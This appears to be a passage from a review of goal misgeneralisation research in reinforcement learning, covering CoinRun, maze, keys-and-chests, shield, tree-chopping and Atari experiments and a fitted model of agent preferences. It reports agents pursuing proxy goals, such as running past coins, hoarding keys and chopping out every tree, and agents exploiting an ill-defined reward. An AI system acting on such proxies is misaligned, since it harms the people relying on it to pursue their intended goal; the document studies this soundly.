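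They tested this on continuous control tasks, where actions are quantities such as forces. In one, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and they shrank the range of angles that earned reward to 1% of its usual size. Deep Bisimulation for Control did badly. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that doesn't use bisimulation, solved the task but failed when they added irrelevant random numbers to the observation. A modified bisimulation method succeeded with and without the random numbers. It limited the length of the feature vectors and gave the agent a bonus for reaching states that its model predicted badly. The modified method also learned a simulated robotics task with sparse reward and videos playing in the background, on which the original method made no progress.

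The modified method can also train the features to predict which action led from one state to the next. This protects information about things the agent can influence. B doesn't move when the agent acts, so information about B would get little protection. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong themselves warn that removing information unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

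*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) addresses the collapse by using predicted rewards instead of actual ones in the distance. It proves that the average distance between zero-reward states stays above zero as long as the predictor makes random errors. The theorem rules out total collapse, but it doesn't determine which differences between states survive, and it gives no reason to expect B's position to survive over any other detail.

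### When the network loses its ability to learn

An agent may also be slow to learn about B because its network has become worse at learning anything new. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, call this capacity loss. To measure it, they take a partly trained network, train it for a fixed time to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network, and record the remaining error.

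They first trained networks on 30 such random tasks in a row, using 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Most of the networks, especially the small ones, became worse at fitting new targets, but very large networks became better. Agents that had learned Atari games by estimating the value of each action also became somewhat worse at fitting random targets in most of the games tested.

Sparse reward did more damage to the features themselves. Lyle and colleagues measured feature rank, the number of independent directions in which the last hidden layer's outputs varied across 5,000 game states, ignoring very small variations. It fell consistently only in games with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where some agents' features collapsed almost completely. One agent's features also collapsed in a version of Pong with sparser rewards, and the agent solved the game only after they recovered.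 *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also concludes that a network can recover from collapse, but its policy doesn't improve until it does. Lyle and colleagues reduced the problem by adding outputs that had to stay close to their initial values, which considerably improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge.

This mechanism is probably weak in the grid game. Even a random walk finds A fairly often on 25 squares, so the network doesn't spend long fitting a reward of zero. It may matter much more in large environments where the agent rarely finds anything. An experimenter can test for this mechanism by training the same network on an unrelated task. If the network learns that task as slowly as it learns to reach B, its slowness is not evidence that it failed to encode B in particular.

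### A helper that reads the agent's features

The best-known evidence that an agent's features can lack an object comes from CoinRun, the platform game in which Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to move right and ran past a coin placed elsewhere. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could avoid this failure by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. They trained one PPO agent with the coin at the far right and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. Then they ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and every other outcome gave 0.

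They first let the agent ask for help when it was uncertain which action to take. They tried five measures of uncertainty, including the probability of its most likely action. The agent did better with each of the five than with no help, and the measures did not differ significantly. But it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there, and rarely when it met the misplaced coin.

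Trinh and colleagues then trained an anomaly detector on observations from the original levels, so that the agent would ask for help when something looked unusual. One version took the screen image as input, and another took the activations of the agent's penultimate layer. The second worked better, but its requests did not correlate with the appearance of the coin. Asking at random moments, a much simpler method, clearly beat the five uncertainty measures and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. They suspect that random requests work because many of them come early, before the agent has passed the coin.

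To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two helpers directly on the levels with misplaced coins. At every step, each helper selected either the agent or the expert to act. The helper that received the screen images selected the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received the output of the agent's penultimate layer selected the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second helper mostly selected the expert near ledges, where coins often lay and where the expert could judge the jump. The researchers infer that the agent's features do not capture the coin's existence.

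The inference is plausible, but this evidence for it is indirect. The helper is also a policy trained by reward, so it can ignore information it receives, just as the agent in the grid game can. The helper that asked near ledges may also have had little to gain from locating the coin, since both helpers far outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone. It did ask less than half as often when the coin was present. This could be because ledges and coins appear together in some pattern, or because the features contain some information about the coin. The two percentages can't distinguish these explanations.

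The anomaly detectors don't show whether the agent's features still represent the coin. The detector that read screen images barely improved on the uncertainty measures, although the images contain the coin. Trinh and colleagues point out that the coin occupies very few pixels. A detector can therefore miss the coin in data that includes it, and this may also have happened with the agent's features.

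A better test would be to train a probe to predict the coin's position from each layer of the frozen agent, on levels where the coin is placed at random. The baseline should be an untrained network of the same design, because even random filters preserve much of an image. If the probe did worse on the trained agent than on the untrained network, training would have removed information about the coin. If it succeeded on an early layer but failed on the penultimate one, the network would be detecting the coin and then discarding its position, and adapting to a moved coin might require retraining only the later layers.

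Trinh and colleagues also conclude that PPO fails to capture things that are not immediately relevant to reward. But the coin was the only source of reward, so if its features are missing, the likelier reason is blocking, because the agent could already tell where to go from the right-hand wall.

### Looking inside the policy

Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, avoided the need for a probe by training a policy that people can read: a decision tree, which chooses an action through a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the observation. Marton trained it with PPO in DistShift, a small gridworld where the agent must get past lava to a goal. The goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved this level consistently with only two rules, which were to keep an empty square on the agent's left and not to step into lava. The first rule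 made the agent follow the wall, which happened to lead to the goal.

When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Marton presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but getting stuck is closer to a capability failure. Neural network policies failed in the same way, but the reason can't be read from their weights. After the agent was retrained with random positions, its decision tree included tests for the goal, and it could solve the new levels.

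A tree has no inner features apart from its tests, so failing to act on an object and failing to encode it are almost the same thing. This makes the result clear, but the result can't show whether a neural network with the same behaviour would also lack the goal. Even in Marton's method, an ordinary neural network estimates the return during training, and it may have represented things that the tree did not.

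Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one such network, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO to find cheese that was always somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time. It was more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was close to the point where the routes split.

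A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 map of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the maps and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They tested whether the network used these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

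Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a chosen part of the maze. The agent ignored some of these artificial targets, just as it ignored some real cheese. This suggests that the agent often detects the cheese it walks past, but later layers give more weight to the corner. Moving the real cheese influenced the agent more than editing all 11 channels did, so those channels are only part of the mechanism.

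The evidence here is much stronger than in CoinRun, because Mini and colleagues altered the representation and observed the effect. Both results may still be right. During training, the cheese could be on any free square in a 5×5 region, so an agent that went to the corner without detecting the cheese would often have missed it. The coin was always at the end of the level, and an agent could reach it just by moving right. Langosco and colleagues also trained 14 other maze networks with smaller or larger regions, including one where the cheese was always in the corner square. Finding no cheese channels in that network would support this explanation.

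Neither experiment involves an object that never gave any reward. The maze result shows that an agent can ignore an object it detects, but detecting cheese had helped that network earn reward during training, which isn't true of B. These results don't settle whether PPO networks usually retain the position of an object like B, and the answer probably depends on how much B looks like A.

### The case for discarding information

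Representing everything in the image can also hurt performance. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) studied Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains the agent inside it. Dreamer normally learns its features by reconstructing the whole image. When they replaced the plain backgrounds of six simulated control tasks with videos of driving, Dreamer failed at all six because it used up its capacity on the traffic. They then had it reconstruct only the parts of the image that mattered for the task, such as the robot's body. Given exact outlines of those parts, this version did about as well as ordinary Dreamer did with plain backgrounds.

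The benefit was greatest when reward was sparse and so gave little indication of what was relevant. In one task the agent must swing a pole upright and earns reward only while the pole is up. None of the four earlier methods they tested could solve it with videos in the background. Their method scored 521 on average, using outlines from an image model that was given a single labelled example. Without a correction for mistakes in the outlines, the score fell to 408, though results varied enough between runs that the two ranges overlapped.

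They also tested six tasks from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. In the sparse version, the agent gets 1 for each step on which the task is complete and 0 otherwise, for a maximum of 250 per episode. Their method learned faster and performed better than the earlier methods on these tasks. In the ordinary version of the benchmark, it had a particular advantage with small objects, which other methods tended to overlook.

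These gains depend on a person choosing correctly what to keep. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, Kim and colleagues first marked only the cheetah's body as relevant. The agent did worse than ordinary Dreamer without the videos, and they suspected that it also needed to represent the ground. Once they included the ground, it learned faster and did nearly as well as Dreamer without the videos. On the grid, a designer who expects only A to matter would leave B out of the reconstruction and would have no reason to notice until B gave a reward.

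## What happens when objects move, multiply or disappear

Researchers usually find out what an agent has learned to ignore by changing the scene while keeping the reward rule the same. They move the rewarded object, change the proportions of different objects or remove one, and then test the agent without further training. If the score drops, the agent may have relied on something that is now missing or ignored something that now matters, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these causes.

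### The coin in the wrong place

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right end next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. This suggests the agents had learned to move right, which had worked as well as trying to get the coin throughout training.

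An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. In the grid game, suppose A was always in the top right corner during training and the agent learned to go there. It then starts in the bottom left corner, with A placed at random on one of the other 24 squares. Every shortest route to the top right corner enters eight of those squares, so the agent touches A a third of the time without responding to it.

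For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would still collect it. Their trained agents missed the coin less often than this baseline implies, even when the coin had been at the end of every training level. This suggests that the coin had some influence on what the agents did. Trinh and colleagues inferred that the features of a similar agent do not capture the coin, but Langosco and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that those features contain no information about it.

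Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and got a different result. Their agent earned nearly the same average reward over 1,000 episodes whether or not the coin was visible, so its successes were probably accidents. The two groups used different training algorithms, and Shah and colleagues' network had a memory. Langosco and colleagues counted episodes in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. This excludes episodes where the agent died or got stuck, so an agent that died more often would look less prone to goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues' average reward covers every episode. The two results suggest that the agents responded to the coin weakly at most.

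### How many misplaced coins are enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in 2% of the levels, or about 2,000, made the agents much less likely to run past a misplaced coin, and higher proportions helped more. The original 100,000 levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end, so that variety didn't help.

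Such a small proportion of levels with misplaced coins can have a large effect because it prevents blocking. An agent that always runs right soon makes almost no mistakes in the ordinary levels, but it keeps missing the misplaced coins and can only correct those mistakes by responding to the coin.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed uniformly over only the last 20% of the level, and it then collected coins placed anywhere, including the first 80%, where it had never seen one during training.

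A similar change worked less well in mazes. Here the agent is a mouse looking for a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues first trained it with the cheese always in the top right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then enlarged the region where the cheese could lie during training, from the corner square alone up to size 16. Agents got better at finding cheese in random places as the region grew, but they went on using location as a proxy until it was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner was no longer a perfect substitute for going to the cheese. (They also tested mazes in which the objects' colours and shapes changed, which raises a separate question about what agents prefer.)

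The layout of the levels may explain why training required so much more variety in the mazes than in CoinRun. CoinRun levels run from left to right, so an agent that heads right and takes any coin it comes near will find most coins, wherever they are. A similar agent in a maze would go to the top right and look for the cheese there. This works throughout training if the cheese is always placed in a small region in that corner, but fails when the cheese is in the bottom left. Varying an object's position therefore helps only if it makes the agent's shortcut fail during training, which is one reason Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied methods that select training mazes by regret.

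### The actor and the critic learned different things

PPO trains a network with two outputs. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the agent's expected return from its current situation. Training uses this estimate as the baseline b when it updates the actor. In CoinRun, the actor and critic learned different proxies.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the end of the level. When the researchers mapped which pixels affected its estimate, the wall at the end had at least as much effect as the coin.

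In the next test, the end wall was permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had followed the critic's estimate, the agent should have stopped there or come back. Instead, in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. This rules out "go to the wall" as a description of the actor's goal, although that description would have fitted the earlier tests equally well.

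Training did little to make the actor and critic agree in this situation. Touching the coin ended the episode, so the agent would rarely if ever have stood at the wall with no coin beside it, and it never went through the wall. The result also means that a researcher can't predict what an agent will do from the critic's estimates alone. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values.

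### More keys than chests

An agent can also fail by not ignoring something that has become useless. Langosco and colleagues built a maze game with keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it, uses up one key for each chest it opens, and gets reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

With three keys and six chests, for example, the agent can use every key, but with six keys and three chests, half the keys are useless. The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner, and spent the rest of the episode doing this while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes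 visiting chests. They suggest that the agent learned this partly because it came across keys more often than it received reward.

The discount factor in the experiments was 0.999, so a detour of 20 moves for a spare key reduces the value of later rewards by only 2%. Collecting too many keys therefore lowers the return only slightly if the agent still opens every chest. The loss is much larger when the agent leaves chests unopened, for example because it keeps trying to collect the keys already in its inventory. Average return on the test levels was much lower than in training, but this comparison is hard to interpret unless both kinds of level offer the same maximum reward.

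### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues studied a case where objects disappear because of what the agent does. Their agent moves around a 14×14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple gives a reward of +1. Colliding with a monster gives a reward of −1 if the agent has no shield. If it has one, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield, with no penalty. The agent can carry up to ten shields. On each turn, a monster has a 20% chance of moving twice, so running away only works temporarily. The best policy is to collect mainly shields while monsters remain and mainly apples once they are gone.

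Agents trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length, and were all tested on episodes of 200 steps. The averages leave out the best and worst run for each length. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, but trained agents had often destroyed them all soon after that. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields and picked up fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. With no monsters left, both groups collected shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random, which suggests that they only picked up shields that happened to be in their way.

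The 25-step agents had been rewarded for eating apples but never for collecting shields. Because monsters were nearly always present, learning to pursue shields only when there were monsters would have earned these agents almost no extra reward, and they learned to do so only partly. Shah and colleagues describe their behaviour as a point on a spectrum between the intended goal and "always prefer shields to apples". The agents could clearly collect apples, so this is a better example of goal misgeneralisation than CoinRun, where it is uncertain how capable the agent was when the coin was misplaced.

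### An agent that ran out of trees

Agents that never stop training can fail in the same way. In another grid by Shah and colleagues, measuring 10×10, the agent gets +1 for each tree it chops down. If n trees are standing, and n is below 10, the chance that a new one appears on any given step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The probability of a new tree growing is about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.087 with one, and one in a million with none. An agent that leaves most of the trees standing can therefore chop more than three times as many in the long run as an agent that leaves only one. An agent that chops the last tree can expect to wait a very long time for another.

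The agent acted and learned in 256 copies of this grid, without episodes or resets. At first it moved at random, rarely chopped anything, and usually had ten trees around it. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and trees became scarcer. But it kept chopping when only one to three were left, and most of the grids lost all their trees. Reward then stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually the agent learned to leave scarce trees alone, and by the end it went after trees only when at least seven were standing. In a version where trees could not regrow from nothing, the agent never recovered.

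Until the trees ran low, chopping faster had always brought more reward, so the agent could not tell from experience whether it should chop as fast as possible or chop sustainably. Shah and colleagues therefore classify this as goal misgeneralisation. The example is less convincing than the shield example, because one would expect the same behaviour from a learner that hasn't yet found out how trees regrow. It does show that continued training isn't a reliable safeguard, because the agent's own skill created the unfamiliar situation and a correction comes too late if the damage is permanent.

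### Atari games that became easier

The experiments so far used environments that researchers had built or modified to separate two goals. Ordinary Atari games can be used to test agents that nobody trained with this in mind. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 of these games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used a larger set of more than 224 variations on over 33 games, made by overwriting values in the game's memory while it ran. Most of the variations make the game easier, since a lower score on a harder game would prove little. In one variation of Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a motorway, the cars stand still.

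Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on 17 games and about 30 variations, and every kind scored significantly worse on the variations overall. Agents trained with IMPALA, which also have a more complex network than the others, did best and still scored above expert human level on average. The researchers also recruited 128 people, who practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. The people adapted far better than the agents.

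This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The people could learn while they played the variation, but the agents' networks were frozen. The agents had also trained on 200 million frames, or more than 38 days of play at normal speed, so they had much longer to form habits than the people did. A fairer test would give the agents a little training on each variation, which would also help to show whether they already had the necessary skills. Still, in many of these games, greater difficulty can't explain the drop in the agents' scores.

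The best-understood failure is in Pong, where the agent relied on the opponent's paddle, largely ignored the ball, and failed when the paddle disappeared. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the paddle and the ball. They trained agents that first convert the screen into a list of objects and the relations between them, then turned the policy into a decision tree that people can read. The tree chose moves mainly by comparing the heights of the two paddles.

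Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The agent's score fell to about the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary PPO networks. The ball was still on the screen, and a policy that follows the ball can win without seeing the opponent. The researchers confirmed this by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again, which produced an agent that could play both versions. The problem had not been apparent in the ordinary networks beforehand, since maps of the pixels that influenced their decisions highlighted both paddles and the ball.

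*HackAtari* treats the Pong result as goal misgeneralisation, but with the opponent hidden, the agent plays about as badly as a random policy, which is closer to a capability failure. Scores also drop in another variation, a clearer test that freezes the opponent's paddle whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. If the agent lines up with the frozen paddle and lets the ball go past, it is competently doing what it learned to do. In general, moving an object that an agent relies on reveals more about the agent's goal than removing the object, because an agent with nothing to follow may just look incompetent.

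In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching the monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total, so agents learn to punch monkeys and ignore the joey. Delfosse and colleagues call this an ill-defined reward and rightly distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, since these agents score well on the reward they were given. When they added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their agents completed the level. Blüml and colleagues describe a variation that removes the monkeys and coconuts, which makes the climb safe. An agent that relied on punching monkeys then loses its source of points, and it has never learned to earn points by reaching the joey.

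Other variations change objects that agents need to attend to in the original game. Freeway agents have to deal with cars, and Davidson and Lake's Frostbite agents failed without the mask for the ice floes. One Frostbite variation lines up the floes and stops them drifting. An agent that does badly on these variations has probably learned a response that depends on how the objects usually move. Practice with objects it had ignored wouldn't solve that problem.

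### Does the agent really have a goal?

In each of these experiments, someone watched the agent and then chose a goal that fitted its behaviour. A sceptic could object that the network only maps images to actions, and that the goal exists in the observer's mind. Langosco and colleagues respond with a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). Instead of asking whether a system has a goal, they ask whether its path is better predicted by describing it as a goal-directed "agent" or as an undirected "device".

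Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their test, a device chooses each move using only its previous move and the kind of square in front of it, while an agent takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional errors. The observer doesn't know the device's rule or the agent's error rate, so the calculation averages over all possibilities.

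Suppose the triangle reaches a balloon in eight moves, and each was the only move on a shortest route. For an agent with that goal, averaging over error rates gives the path a probability of 1/9. The observer had considered the four balloons equally likely goals, which reduces the probability to 1/36. Suppose also that each move happened in a different combination of previous move and square ahead. For a device, the earlier moves then don't help predict the next one, so each move has a probability of 1/4 and the whole path has a probability of about 1 in 65,000. The path is therefore about 1,800 times more probable under the agent description than under the device description.

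In the paper's examples, a triangle's straight path to a balloon favoured describing it as an agent rather than a device by about 940 to one. A path of 66 moves to a balloon only 36 moves away favoured the agent description by even more, because that balloon was hard to reach. The triangle came out as a device when it ran in circles and when it turned at every wall. It also came out as a device, with a probability of 92%, when it moved randomly for 100 steps, though neither description explained that movement well. When it headed for one balloon and then switched to another, it came out as an agent if the calculation allowed changes of goal and as a device otherwise.

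The version of the test that Langosco and colleagues used does not allow changes of goal. They also applied it to rule-generated paths on a 20×20 grid, not to the paths of trained networks. To represent goal misgeneralisation, they used the shortest path to the goal's old position. The high probability they obtained shows that the test can classify a direct route to the wrong place as goal-directed, but not that the CoinRun agent had a goal.

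CoinRun may be the weakest case for talking about goals. "Keep going right, and jump if something is in the way" is a reactive rule much like the one for turning at walls, and it describes the agent's behaviour fairly well, including its passage through the permeable wall. The maze agent is harder to describe with such a rule, because the route to the top right corner is different in every maze and sometimes leads away from the corner. Its network has no memory and makes no explicit plan, but that doesn't rule out describing it as having a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network is entirely reactive, yet the simplest description of it is that it wants to win.

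*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle, since the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. Orseau and colleagues themselves present their result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge. For the experiments here, it may be enough to treat a goal as a prediction of how the agent will behave in new situations, which can turn out to be wrong. Shah and colleagues define goals this way, without requiring the network to represent a goal internally. By this standard, "go to the top right corner" is a poor description of the maze network that Mini and colleagues examined, because the network usually took the mouse to the cheese when the two routes diverged.

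## How agents choose between objects their training did not rank

An agent that has learned to reach red crosses has never had to choose between a blue cross and a red ring. Going to either one, or ignoring both, would be consistent with what its training rewarded. If a goal is a prediction of how the agent will behave in new situations, that prediction is hard to make here. Brown and Young tried to make that prediction from the agent's training history alone.

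### 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects

The goal objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which makes 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each for 3 million steps, in the 8×8 mazes described earlier. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained 190 more agents to study the effect of distractors.

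Brown and Young added a colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that had never been goals, which brought the test set to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

### What the agents preferred

Brown and Young first checked whether the agents chose consistently when shown unfamiliar pairs of objects. They gave each object a score, as in the Elo system for rating chess players, and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B was σ(score of A − score of B). For each agent, they fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. So an agent that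 prefers blue crosses to red rings, and red rings to black diamonds, will usually prefer blue crosses to black diamonds. A network that simply responds more strongly to some patterns of pixels would also choose consistently, so this result doesn't show that the network stores a score for each object.

Brown and Young set the score for reaching no object to zero. The average score for other objects was negative, so the agents typically didn't pursue most of them. The test doesn't show whether the agents detected the objects they passed up. Agents pursued more objects if their goals had included more features. For example, the goals of an agent trained on a red cross and then a black ring had included four features, compared with two for an agent with one stage of training.

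Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on the shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the most influence of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least. Agents trained on black goals relied on shape.

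Agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it had also come to value crosses. Brown and Young found the same pattern when they compared agents whose training differed in only one feature of the first goal.

If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and, as in blocking, added little value to the new one. The order of training therefore mattered. For example, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it came in the second goal than if it came in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

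### A model of how preferences form

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the real network's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, w, and updates these numbers as if they were the weights of a very small policy.

It describes each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1 and the rest are 0. The object's value to the agent is then

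v = φ · Sw

S is a 10×10 table, the same for every agent, that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = σ(v), where v is the goal's value. If there are several objects, the agent reaches one of them or nothing, with the probability of each option proportional to e^v. Reaching nothing has a value of 0.

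Training changes w to increase

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The function h measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Including it keeps p below 1, and a larger τ represents an agent that is less reliable at reaching its goal. If there is no distractor, each update is

Δw = (1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ_g

where φ_g describes the goal and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is the same slope that governed learning in the one-decision game. The updates stop when v reaches 1/τ, because 1 − τv is then zero. For a second stage of training, the model starts from the w that the first stage produced and repeats the process with the new goal.

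Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a starting value for w to the agents' choices, a total of 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents. The fitted τ is 0.698, so a goal's value after training is 1/0.698 = 1.43, and the model's agent reaches the goal 81% of the time.

### Predicting choices after training on a red cross

We can calculate what the model predicts for other objects by hand. If w starts at zero, training on goal g gives object o the value

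v(o) = 1.43 × M(o, g) / M(g, g)

M(o, g) measures how similar the two objects are. It is the sum of four entries in the table SSᵀ, one for each way of pairing a feature of o with a feature of g. These are the entries needed when the goal is a red cross:

| Feature of the other object | Similarity to red | Similarity to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.414 |
| Blue | −0.477 | −0.125 |
| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 |
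| Plus | 0.587 | −1.025 |
| Ring | 0.449 | −1.456 |

The similarity of a red cross to itself is 4.516 − 0.414 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 12.570. The similarity of a blue cross to a red cross is −0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 7.866, so the blue cross has a value of 1.43 × 7.866/12.570 = 0.90. The same calculation gives values of 0.42 for a red plus and −0.18 for a blue ring. In a maze with a blue cross and a red plus, the model's agent would therefore reach the cross first 49% of the time, the plus first 31% of the time, and neither 20% of the time.

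Starting every entry of w at zero makes the agent pursue unrelated objects too often. A blue ring would have a value of −0.18, and the agent would still reach it 45% of the time if there were nothing else in the maze. The fitted model instead starts every entry at −0.372, which gives every object a negative value before training. Repeating the calculation from there gives values of 0.57 for the blue cross, −1.02 for the red plus and −2.20 for the blue ring, and the agent reaches a lone blue ring only 10% of the time. The blue ring's value was already −1.84 before training, so training on red crosses hardly changed it. In the model, an agent trained without distractors ignores unrelated objects mainly because it never learned to pursue them.

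The model also reproduces the effects of a second stage. This table shows how much the features "red" and "cross" contribute to an object's value, again starting from zero:

| Training | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 |

After training on a red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.60, mostly because it is red. The second stage only needs to add 0.83, and part of that also goes to red, so the cross shape gains little value. If the agent learns about the red cross first, it keeps most of the value it gave to the cross shape.

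Old preferences persist because the agent loses nothing by keeping them. For example, if it trains on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, it sees no blue diamonds in the second stage. In the model, the value of a blue diamond still falls slightly, from 1.43 to 1.30, because the two objects' features have slightly negative similarities.

### What a distractor changes

A distractor adds another term to the update:

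Δw = c p_g [(1 − p_g) Sᵀφ_g − p_d Sᵀφ_d], where c = 1 + τ log((1 − p_g)/p_g)

Here p_g and p_d are the probabilities that the agent reaches the goal and the distractor, and φ_d describes the distractor. The term with the minus sign lowers the value of the distractor's features. It is large when the agent often goes to the distractor and shrinks as the agent stops doing so, much as the push on w_B shrank in the one-decision game.

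This term can also change what the agent learns about the goal. Suppose the goal is a red cross and w starts at zero. Without a distractor, the first update raises the value of the cross shape about twice as much as the value of red. With a red ring as a distractor, the agent is initially equally likely to reach the goal, the ring or nothing, and the first update raises the value of the cross shape nearly six times as much as the value of red. The agent learns from the red ring that being red isn't enough to earn the reward. It wouldn't learn this from a blue ring, so the features an agent learns to disregard depend on which distractors it meets.

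The model treats going to the distractor as failing to reach the goal, whereas an agent in the mazes could walk over the distractor and continue to the goal, losing only 0.1 for each extra step. The model therefore exaggerates the penalty, but this did not seem to hurt its predictions much. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained without distractors, it predicted the choices of agents trained with them about as accurately as when they fitted it to all the data. This is only indirect evidence for the extra term. Their analysis of preference patterns covers only agents trained without distractors, so it doesn't measure how far a distractor's own features fell in value.

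### How accurate the model is

Brown and Young measured the error in the predicted probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Assuming that all three outcomes were equally likely gave an error of 0.368. The full model's error was 0.151, and 0.153 on agents left out of the fitting. In 88% of pairs, the model also correctly identified which object an agent reached more often. This fell to 79% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, so the model's success comes partly from predicting when an agent will reach nothing.

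Brown and Young also tested simpler versions of the model. One considered only the last stage of training, and its error was 0.204, which confirms that earlier goals still mattered. Another included both stages but ignored their order, and its error was 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. So the order of training affects some agents but explains little of the overall variation. The full model had a clearer advantage over the version that ignored order when both were fitted to agents with one stage of training and used to predict agents with two. Its error was 0.185, compared with 0.202 for the simpler version.

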